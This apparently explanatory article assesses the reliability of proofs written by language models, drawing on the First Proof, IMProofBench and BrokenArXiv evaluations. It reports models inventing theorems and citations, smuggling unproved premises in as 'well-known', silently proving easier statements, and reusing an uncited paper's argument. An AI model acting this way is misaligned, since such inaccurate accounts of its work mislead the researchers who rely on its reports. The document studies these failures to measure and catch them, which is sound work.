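# How reliable are proofs and philosophical arguments written with heavy use of language models?

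## What a proof and a philosophical argument must do, and where a language model comes in

A language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces text. Mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers now use these models to draft arguments, look for mistakes in them and translate them into languages that a computer can check. Some of the resulting papers contain reasoning that no person wrote, and a few contain reasoning that no person has followed line by line. How reliable these papers are depends partly on the model and partly on the kind of argument, because mathematical proofs and philosophical arguments must meet different standards.

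Models can now prove theorems that people had failed to prove for generations. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. A day later, the volunteers behind the proof-checking program Lean certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Models also write wrong proofs that look right. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which describes translating a probability textbook into computer-checked form, warns of fluent arguments that are logically invalid or rest on invented facts. Three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 have already been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). These failures should be compared with those of human papers, which also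 contain errors. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger reports that an AI-run search for counterexamples found that about 6% of 656 preprints from before August 2026 had a central claim that needed reworking.

### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with this argument: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, but it is unsound because both premises are false.

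A true conclusion is not evidence that an argument is valid. The same encyclopedia entry gives this example: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, therefore John Paul II is a pope. Both premises and the conclusion were true when he was alive, but the same reasoning would imply that a cook who lived there was a pope. Anyone who judges proofs only by their conclusions will therefore accept some invalid ones. Likewise, a theorem can be true even if a proof of it has a gap.

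Mathematicians agree on their premises, so they can mostly just check whether an argument is valid. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, credit this near-universal acceptance of the foundations for the field's rare ability to settle its disputes. Their example is Edward Nelson, who made a claim far outside the mainstream in 2011 when he announced that the Peano axioms, the standard basis of arithmetic, contradict one another. Other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument and Nelson agreed, which ended the dispute in a way that is rare in philosophy.

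### Informal proof, formal proof and Lean

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the exact definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago. A proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ ("if Aⱼ, then Aᵢ"). A theorem is the last statement of such a sequence. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in this form.

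Mathematicians submit informal proofs, which use ordinary mathematical prose and rely on the reader to fill in routine steps. For example, an informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can consist of the line 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A formal proof must also specify what kind of number a and b are, define "even", and name the law of arithmetic that justifies moving the 2 outside the bracket. That detail is unnecessary for even numbers, but in a hundred-page paper the phrase "by standard arguments" can replace many steps. Klowden and Tao say that referees do not always check such papers line by line. Experienced readers fall back on what Klowden and Tao call "smell", the impression of competence or trouble they get from a text before examining its steps.

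Mathematicians have been able to judge proofs reasonably well by smell, their sense of whether an argument looks right, because people who cannot get an argument right usually cannot make it look right either. But developers train language models to produce text that resembles correct proofs, so a model's proof can look right and still contain an elementary error. Klowden and Tao mention the assertion that all odd numbers are prime. Errors that crude have probably become rarer. By October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) were calling AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. But if a model makes fewer and subtler mistakes in equally polished prose, the remaining ones are no easier to detect by smell.

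A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step, so checking it doesn't depend on a reader's impressions. Lean, the most popular such language among mathematicians (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*), is also the program that does the checking. The user writes the definitions, states the theorem and supplies the proof. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library that held over 250,000 theorems in December 2025 (*AI for Mathematics*, 2026). Every proof must then pass a check by the kernel, the small trusted component around which the rest of Lean is built (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalizing a proof by hand takes five to ten times as much work as writing it in prose. Language models now do much of this translation, which is called autoformalization, and Taylor gives instructions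 that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to have their own results checked.

Lean's kernel checks less than newcomers tend to assume. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), a project in which a mathematician directed an AI system that wrote all the Lean, gives three conditions for trusting such work: the code must compile, contain no placeholders for missing proofs, and depend only on Lean's basic axioms. Meeting these conditions certifies the proof of the statement as written, but the mathematician must still judge whether that statement is the one they intended.

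### Why philosophical arguments have no such checker

Computers can check the logic of a philosophical argument once someone has put it into symbols, and occasionally they find a flaw. The best-known case is Kurt Gödel's notes for an ontological argument, which argues for God's existence from definitions and general principles instead of observation. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) recount in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* how the automatic theorem prover Leo-II found that the premises in the unedited notes contradict one another, which philosophers had missed.

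The trouble came from Gödel's definition of essence. He called a property the essence of a thing if it entails all the thing's properties, where Y entails Z if, necessarily, whatever has Y also has Z. A property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself, entails every property, because nothing could ever have it and lack another. It therefore counts as the essence of everything, and together with Gödel's other axioms this yields a contradiction. Dana Scott, when transcribing the notes, had added a clause requiring a thing to have its own essence. Computer checks confirmed that Scott's version of the argument is valid. They also confirmed an awkward consequence that a philosopher had already noticed: Scott's premises imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, so nothing could have gone otherwise.

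That is useful, but it leaves open whether God exists. The argument rests on axioms about "positive" properties, and a reader who dislikes where they lead can reject one, as several philosophers have. Gödel assumed that a property is positive exactly when its negation is not. C. Anthony Anderson kept only half of this axiom (if a property is positive, its negation is not) and adjusted two definitions to make the argument valid again, but his version allows more than one Godlike being. A proof checker can confirm that each set of premises implies its conclusion, but it cannot show which set to accept, and philosophy has no library of premises, comparable to Mathlib, that everyone accepts.

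A key term can also change meaning from one step to the next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries". If we add the premise that visiting dignitaries is never any fun, it seems to follow that the King and Queen are not having fun. The inference is valid only if both sentences are about paying a visit to dignitaries, and the first could instead mean that the King and Queen are themselves the dignitaries. Melvin Fitting found a subtler ambiguity of the same general sort in Gödel's argument. "Positive" might apply to a property understood as a concept, which different things could satisfy in different circumstances, or to the fixed collection of things that have the property. Kirchner and colleagues report that the second reading blocks the consequence that every truth is necessary while leaving Scott's argument largely unchanged.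 A writer using a formal language has to pick one reading, but in English prose each sentence can seem true on its own while a key term changes meaning between them.

Philosophers often test a general theory against an imagined case. This is called the method of cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) illustrates it with Edmund Gettier's story of Smith and Jones. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realizing it. Smith's belief is true and well supported, but most people who hear the story judge that he did not know it. Their judgment is defeasible evidence against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a good enough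 theory or a good enough explanation of why people are misled could outweigh it.

Philosophers dispute how much such judgments are worth. Robert Cummins argued that they should discard intuition because they have no independent way to calibrate it, as one would calibrate an instrument. The usual reply is that this demand would also rule out perception and memory, since whatever was used to calibrate them would itself need calibrating. Others, including Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch, deny that philosophers rely on intuitions and hold that they rely on arguments about the cases instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides against Cummins's argument but concedes that nobody uses the senses to find out whether a hypothetical case is a case of knowledge. So if a model writes that a case "clearly" shows something, readers have no outside measurement to test that claim against.

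### Where a model enters, and what counts as heavy assistance

To produce a proof or philosophical argument, someone has to choose the question, find the main idea, write out the steps and check them. In mathematics someone may then translate the result into Lean, and in any field someone writes an abstract stating what the paper shows. A model can take over any of these jobs. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, an account of daily practice, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) mentions using models to find references, suggest approaches, search for counterexamples and attempt proofs. When an argument looks promising, Idrissi asks two or three other models what is wrong with it, then reads it critically. Their objections save time, but Idrissi does not treat their agreement as enough to show that the argument is correct.

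The stages can also come in a different order. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how two AI systems working together produced a Lean proof for problem 728 on the list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A person, Sothanaphan, then turned the code into an argument that people could read.

Assistance is heavy when the model supplies steps of the argument itself, not only its wording or references. Correcting an author's English is light assistance, and so is finding a theorem that the author then applies. Proving even a single lemma (a minor result used to prove the main one) is heavy assistance, because the main theorem then depends on reasoning the author did not produce. Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but forbid it to prove "Theorem A". That seems right as far as reliability goes, because a false lemma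 can invalidate the theorem's proof. In philosophy, the equivalent would be a model that comes up with the distinction that a reply to an objection depends on. The assistance is still heavy if the author rewrites every sentence afterward.

Published scales of AI involvement measure who runs the work rather than how heavy the assistance is. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels, from research without AI to full autonomy, with "human-led, AI-assisted" and "human-verified, AI-executed" work in between. At the top level of the scale in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the model acts as a research associate, working for hours or days on a plan that the researcher has outlined and reviews from time to time. Work at that level nearly always involves heavy assistance, but a closely supervised project can too.

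### Four kinds of failure

An argument can fail in many ways. Four of them matter most for work written with models.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | A line does not follow from the lines before it. | "The number n² is divisible by 4. Therefore n is divisible by 4." |
| Hidden assumption | The argument needs a condition that it does not state. | "Every number in the set S is below 1. Let m be the largest of them." |
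| Correct proof of the wrong statement | The proof is valid, but it proves something other than the intended claim. | "To show: one key opens every door. Proof: each door came with a key that opens it." |
| Overclaim | The text asserts more than the argument shows. | "Theorem: this timetable is the best possible for two trains. Abstract: we solve railway timetabling." |

The invalid step in the table fails for n = 6, since 36 is divisible by 4 but 6 is not. The step is tempting because it resembles a true rule, that if a prime number such as 2 divides n², it also divides n. Such errors are hard to spot in fluent text because readers see what looks like a familiar step and don't check it.

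Hidden assumptions are common, and most do no harm. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" leaves out the premise that bachelors are unmarried, and no one will object. But the proof about the set S works only if S has a largest member, and the set of all numbers below 1 has none. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) lists missing hypotheses among the small mistakes common in published mathematics, and often the repair is just to state the hypothesis. In philosophy, the unstated premise may be the point in dispute. "She could not have done otherwise, so she did not act freely" assumes that freedom requires alternatives, which many philosophers deny.

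When a proof establishes the wrong statement, checking its steps more carefully will not help. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem tacitly excludes zero. If a model lets a, b and c be zero, it can use 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ to produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. A formal statement that differs in meaning from its informal original is called a misformalization. A similar error is familiar from bad philosophy, where an author soundly refutes a position that no opponent holds.

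An overclaim can concern a result's truth, generality, novelty or relevance to some larger question. Even light assistance can introduce one, since a model asked only to polish an abstract can change "for two trains" to "for trains". Lean does not prevent this, because its kernel checks the formal proof and not the abstract. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) anticipates a time when AI systems generate far more formal proofs than people can review line by line, and it still leaves people to check that the formal claims match "the mathematics being advertised".

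## Proofs written by models and marked by experts

The most direct way to measure how often models make these mistakes is to give them problems whose solutions nobody has published and ask specialists to mark the complete proofs. Few groups have done this because it takes so much expert time. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, needed thirty referees to mark the answers to ten problems. The best system it tested passed 6 of 10 problems in June 2026 and 9 of a different 10 in October.

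### First Proof's trial round, February 2026

First Proof began with ten lemmas from its founders' unpublished work. The founders posted the statements in February in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) and released their own proofs, none longer than five pages, a week later. The proofs had never appeared online before, so no model could have been trained on them. Anyone could take part, and the founders did not mark the entries or verify how much of the work people had done.

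Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports informal results for the ten lemmas. The best public models proved two in the founders' own tests. Outside groups that linked several models together to criticize one another's work managed one more. An unreleased OpenAI model appeared to have proved five, and Google DeepMind's system Aletheia six, although specialists disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs.

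OpenAI had posted attempts at all ten problems on February 14. Its staff at first thought that the proof for problem 2, a question in representation theory, was likely correct. By February 20, when OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its staff had concluded from First Proof's official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that the proof was wrong. According to the same page, the staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand steps after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. The score of five therefore reflects the work of both the model and the people who prompted it and chose among its attempts.

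The entries were hard to check. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some wrong proofs cited a real theorem as if it were stronger than it is, and others had a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, to which one of the founders belongs. The founders decided to run the next round themselves and pay referees to mark it.

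### The second batch, June 2026

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collects ten new problems from fields ranging from computability theory to metric geometry. Each had a human proof of at most eight pages, which a referee had checked. In April the contributors tried the problems on several public models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten. The organizers dropped two other candidate problems because a model had shown that they followed quickly from published results.

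Four systems took the test between May 28 and June 1, 2026. Each had 24 hours, one attempt per problem and no human help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to propose, check and revise a proof. ProofCouncil, built by teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, built by a team at UCLA, ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

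Two or three specialists marked each solution without knowing which system had written it. They chose among four grades:

- essentially flawless, where any complaint concerns style;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw that takes significant work to repair;
- reject, for a strategy that nobody can clearly salvage.

Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The organizers told them to count a revision as minor if an expert in the area could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. A pass, meaning either of the top two grades, is therefore a judgment about the mathematics, and some passing papers would have had trouble getting into a journal.

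Nature called this the first test to combine research-level problems that were absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
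| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of server errors at OpenAI. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got the top grade on that problem, so the organizers find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. This is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best result as "six or seven". The Momus team reported that technical faults had corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, so its score is a poor measure of the underlying model.

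Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed and 22 failed. At least five of the failed solutions were labelled as partial in the text, so a reader can set them aside quickly. The others take more effort. But even an openly partial result can take specialists' time to assess, as ProofCouncil's did on problem 4, where its attempt cost $951 and no system made substantial progress.

Referees complained repeatedly that solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail and skipped the difficult ones. ChatGPT's attempt at problem 8, on matroids, was mostly clear, but at the crucial step it gave a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works. ProofCouncil's attempt at the same problem relied on a "fact" for which it cited two works. One covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees think the fact is probably true, but they spent a lot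 of time on it and agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

The reviewers flagged missing or incorrect references in more than half of the 39 solutions. The worst case was problem 2. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, Schwartz then wrote a variant that the theorem does not directly cover. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil's version followed the paper almost line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, and never cited it. The UCLA solution cited two older papers on the subject, which led one reviewer, evidently Schwartz, to write that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author who did this would have been accused of plagiarism. All three solutions passed because their mathematics was correct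 or easy to correct. But missing citations affect reliability as well as credit, because readers who don't know where a result comes from have a harder time checking that it supports the step where it is used. In problem 9, for example, ProofCouncil called some results "standard" that had appeared only in recent papers.

### A wrong proof that looked right

Problem 5 is an example of how a small error can invalidate a proof. It concerns a random curve whose two ends stay fixed at height zero. The curve smooths out over time as heat does, random noise disturbs it everywhere, and it gets an extra push wherever it touches zero. An invariant measure for this process is a probability distribution over curves such that, if the starting curve follows it, so does the curve at every later time. The task was to prove or disprove that the process has at most one invariant measure.

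ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented an argument as a complete proof that there is. It first showed, correctly, that the process has an invariant measure, μ. It then used absolute continuity to rule out a second one. Roughly, this means that the process, followed over time from a given starting curve, has no chance of visiting any set of curves to which μ gives probability zero. ChatGPT cited a theorem as proof that this holds for every starting curve. But the theorem proves it only for almost every starting curve, so it could fail for a set of starting curves to which μ gives probability zero.

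A simpler process, in which a point moves between 0 and 1, shows why the exceptions matter. If the point is at 0, it stays there. From anywhere else, it jumps at each step to a uniformly random position. The uniform distribution is invariant, since a uniformly random point has probability zero of being exactly 0. Absolute continuity holds from every starting position except 0, and so from almost every starting position. But the distribution that puts all its probability on 0 is also invariant, and a theorem about almost every starting position cannot exclude it, because 0 is the one exception.

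The error was easy to miss because so much around it was right. The theorem was real, the first half of the proof was sound, and the text presented absolute continuity from each starting curve as the "key point", as though it had dealt with the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find the mistake subtle. All three referees rejected the solution, but they gave the top grade on this problem to ProofCouncil, which used the same underlying model. ProofCouncil's proof established an absolute continuity result by carefully estimating the extra push, a different route from the contributors' own.

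ChatGPT's attempt at problem 4 was cruder. It invented a theorem, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The theorem was essentially the statement that ChatGPT had to prove.

In problem 3, two systems made nearly the same mistake. A total weight of 1 is divided among several coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p, however the weight is divided. The condition fails for three equal coins when p = 0.4, because at least two must land heads, and the chance of that is only 0.352. The contributors suspect that the condition holds for all p up to 1/3, but they could prove it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ChatGPT and the UCLA harness each offered a proof for the whole range that rested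 on two lemmas, one comparing unequal weights with equal ones and the other giving an estimate for equal weights. Neither lemma appears to be in the sources they cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA version of the comparison, and noted that a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's would settle a version of an open conjecture. Both systems ran on GPT-5.5 Pro, so their agreement would have given a user very little evidence that either proof was correct.

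### The third batch, October 2026

Between October 2 and 5, 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's model on its own, and Siege was a set of instructions from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5.5. ProofCouncil was tested again, with newer models. MerLean, another academic harness, also ran on OpenAI models, and Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

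Thirty referees now marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of models in formal mathematics, explains that under the new rule for correctness, a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero. The rule penalized systems for wasting referees' time with wrong proofs. A solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

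ProofCouncil solved 9 of the 10 problems, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3 and Humanize none. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege submitted nothing for five problems. Three of its five answers were therefore correct. This rate is no better than GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten, but five answers are too few to tell whether Siege's abstentions were well chosen.

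Citations improved more slowly than the mathematics. According to First Proof (2026), referees found the citations adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition, though four got full marks. The ProofCouncil harness solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, but it cost $1,888 for the batch, compared with $36. The organizers plan a fourth batch for January 2027.

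*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the June and October results, since both the problems and the scoring changed. Ten problems are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of research problems, 6 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 31% and 83%. Still, newer models did better on problems whose human proofs were allowed to be longer, which fits the other evidence from that year.

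### Using these scores to judge a paper

First Proof can give an error rate because it fixes the problems in advance, marks every answer and allows no human help in solving them. Announcements of solved problems lack these controls. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom list what these announcements usually leave out: the number of failed attempts, the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Their list draws on Terence Tao, whose *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) singles out First Proof as an independent assessment. Tao also helped lead the UCLA team that entered First Proof's second batch.

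The June scores cover models that were public on May 28, 2026, not the ones people use now. Since then models have settled open problems far beyond First Proof's lemmas. In July Levent Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and, within four days, had repaired another fourteen. These figures look much better than First Proof's 22 failures in 39, but they aren't directly comparable, because First Proof marked everything that its systems submitted, while OpenAI released results for fewer than a tenth of the problems it had tried.

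The choice of problems matters just as much. GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems in First Proof's third batch but only 3% of the 68 open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom set, with a budget of $300 per problem. First Proof's problems are easier in one respect, because each has a fairly short proof that someone has already found. But in June they were harder than a typical lemma, because the organizers had selected problems that ordinary public models failed to solve in half an hour. A mathematician who asks a model for a routine lemma should expect a higher success rate than 6 in 10.

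The scores also don't apply directly to a paper whose author has filtered or corrected the model's output. A competent author who discards bad attempts and repairs gaps will publish fewer errors than the raw output contains. An author without the expertise to notice that "almost every" has become "every" may mostly discard the proofs that look bad and keep the ones that are wrong but persuasive. No First Proof round measured how often either happens.

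### IMProofBench

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) is a private, growing collection of problems that provides more information about the kinds of error models make than First Proof, which gives a snapshot every few months. Its current version has 77 problems from 44 mathematicians, ranging from graduate oral exam questions to 23 open research questions. Another specialist reviews each problem before it is added. Models can search the web, run programs and use mathematical software.

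The person who wrote a problem marks the answers to it without knowing which model produced them. Marks run from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. The marker also records whether an answer contains faulty logic, invented facts, miscalculations or conceptual errors. One problem asks for a closed formula that counts certain graphs with three edges. GPT-5 worked out the answer, including an exceptional case, and got 3. Grok-4 gave only a sketch, with a formula that still contained a long sum, and got 2.

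Among models that were public in early 2026, GPT-5.4 completely solved the most problems, an estimated 49%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46% and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 32% each. These are estimates because not every marker had time to mark every model's answers. GPT-5.4 had only 39 marked answers, and a statistical model estimated the rest from the difficulty of each question and the strength of each system. The margin of error is around 7 points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be better than GPT-5.4.

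Many problems also come with short questions that have a single correct answer, such as a number. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on these, well above its rate of complete proofs, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.51. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the proof leading to it is complete. Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer.

Markers found a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept in 10% of all solutions. Schmitt and colleagues say that some misconceptions were so deep that no professional in the area would be likely to have them. Faulty logic was more common, appearing in 42% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, usually as an unfounded assumption or a false implication. Models also cited results that do not exist. They almost never declined to answer, even on the open problems, although the contributors would have strongly preferred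 an admission of failure to a convincing but wrong proof.

A flawed solution typically contained just one simplifying assumption or false claim that made the problem much easier, often introduced as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same shortcut independently, as in First Proof's problem 3. Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that models knowingly concealed these errors, although the researchers often could not see the models' full reasoning.

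Expert marks are imprecise. For 18 of the questions, Schmitt and colleagues had several people mark the same answers. Two markers gave the same score 56% of the time and came within one point of each other 90% of the time, but they agreed on whether the logic was faulty in only 67% of comparisons. They sometimes disagreed because a second marker did not know that a result cited by the model was real, and so marked a good proof as wrong. The regular markers know their own problems better, but the overall scores still deserve more trust than the percentages for particular types of error.

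### Four failure modes, and how often they appeared

In June, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) tried to sort such errors more finely in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*. They read the comments that First Proof's founders had written on failed attempts by public models in the first batch, and distinguished four failure modes. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, write eight proofs for three of the problems. None was correct, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee counted two of the four failure modes in them.

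| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example from the first batch | Count in the eight proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation fabrication | The proof relies on an invented paper, lemma or attribution. | Lemmas credited to work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, though no such lemmas exist | None confirmed |
| Premise smuggling | The proof presents a substantial claim as background knowledge, without proof or citation. | A false claim introduced as "a fundamental result" | 8 of 8 |
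| Silent reformulation | The proof solves an easier problem than the one posed. | A random process built from the very quantities that the problem said not to use | Not counted |
| Local-to-global gap | Each piece of the argument works, but nothing shows that the pieces fit together. | A surface smoothed near each corner, with no check that the smoothings agree where they overlap | Not counted |

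The clearest failure in the group is an example of premise smuggling. One question asked whether two probability distributions from physics are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. They are not equivalent, but Gemini asserted that one of them is equivalent to a third, simpler distribution, called this a fundamental result, and validly deduced the wrong answer from this false claim. A program that looks up citations would not have caught the error, because Gemini gave no citation.

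Banerjee and Bhattacharjee therefore built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks a second model whether the claim needs support. It flagged five claims, all correctly, but in only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini had applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions were not met, without using any such phrase. ChatGPT's error about the random curve was similar, and it would also pass a check that the cited work exists. To catch it, someone has to compare the theorem's exact wording with how the proof uses it.

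The four categories are more useful than the counts, because eight proofs are a tiny sample and the three problems came from those where First Proof's commentary had already pointed to invented citations or premises introduced without justification. The absence of confirmed fabrications also does not carry over to stronger systems. Three months after ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think were tested on the first batch, the more capable ChatGPT 5.5 Pro still invented Guth's theorem.

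### Quality beyond correctness

Referees in First Proof's second batch accepted the UCLA solution to problem 6 as correct, but one found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. Such a proof is less reliable in practice because fewer people will check it carefully.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, May 2026) compares models' proofs on 382 high-school competition problems by how concise they are, how little calculation they need and how easy they are to follow. It also tests whether a model can find several different proofs of the same result, and whether it can use a method the user asks for. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues have since extended the study to newer models. Models did most of the judging, so the results carry less authority than expert marks.

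To measure conciseness, Petrov and colleagues had a strong model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic, then divided the original word count by the new one. A ratio of 2 means half the text was unnecessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least concise, with proofs about 3.5 times as long as necessary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs and used the least calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol was best at following a requested method.

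Most of these qualities were only weakly related to how often a model was right. Petrov and colleagues compared two proofs only when both had passed a correctness check, because they had found that models often write elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they cannot solve a problem. Including the wrong proofs would have rewarded weaker models for arguments that were simple only because they left out the hard part. Users could change a model's style by asking for shorter or simpler proofs, but this often made the proofs moderately less likely to be correct. An author who asks a model to tidy up a proof should therefore check the whole new version.

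## What models do when the statement is false or they are stuck

Every First Proof problem had a human proof, so a correct proof always existed. People who use models for research often don't know whether their conjecture is true, and if it is false, it has no correct proof. A model given a false statement can reject it, report that it has no proof, or write a wrong proof. In the main study from 2025, every model wrote wrong proofs for more than a quarter of the false statements. The best models of late 2026 almost never do this, but some of their competitors still do it often.

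### False claims from recent papers

The most current figures come from BrokenArXiv, a monthly test that researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT run on their platform MathArena. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that they now collect claims that a new paper has just refuted, such as a disproved conjecture, and ask models to prove them. One task is to prove that in some finite group of odd order, two random elements commute with probability exactly 1/17, though no such group exists. The models can run calculations but cannot search the web.

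A grading model gives 3 points for calling the statement false, 2 for admitting that a proof is incomplete or proves a modified statement, 1 for proving a different statement without saying so, and 0 for claiming to prove the false statement. The grader doesn't have to check difficult mathematics, because any claimed proof of the false statement must be wrong. A model that always said it had no proof would score 66.7%.

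| Model | August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, gave 168 answers to the August questions and never claimed to have proved a false statement. It called the statement false in 77 answers and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91, so more than half the time it avoided a false claim without discovering that the statement was false. Gemini 4 Argon's October score averages about 1.2 points out of 3, so at least 40% of its answers must have earned 0 or 1.

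A model could also do well on this test by doubting everything. To check for this, Dekoninck and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol 53 true statements corresponding to the false ones from September, with two attempts at each. It claimed a full proof in 66% of its answers to the true statements and 2% of those to the false ones. If half of a user's conjectures were true and the model behaved as it did here, about 97% of the statements it claimed to prove would be true. If only one conjecture in ten were true, the figure would be about 80%. Dekoninck and colleagues recorded what each answer claimed but did not record whether its argument was valid, so these percentages don't measure how many of the proofs were correct.

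### Changing the statement

Models that get stuck often prove something slightly different, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call silent reformulation. One example comes from the February edition of BrokenArXiv, when its researchers still created false statements by altering true ones. It concerns a game called Lights Out, in which pressing a lamp in a network switches that lamp and its neighbors. All the lamps start on, and a network is extremal if the only way to turn them all off is to press every lamp.

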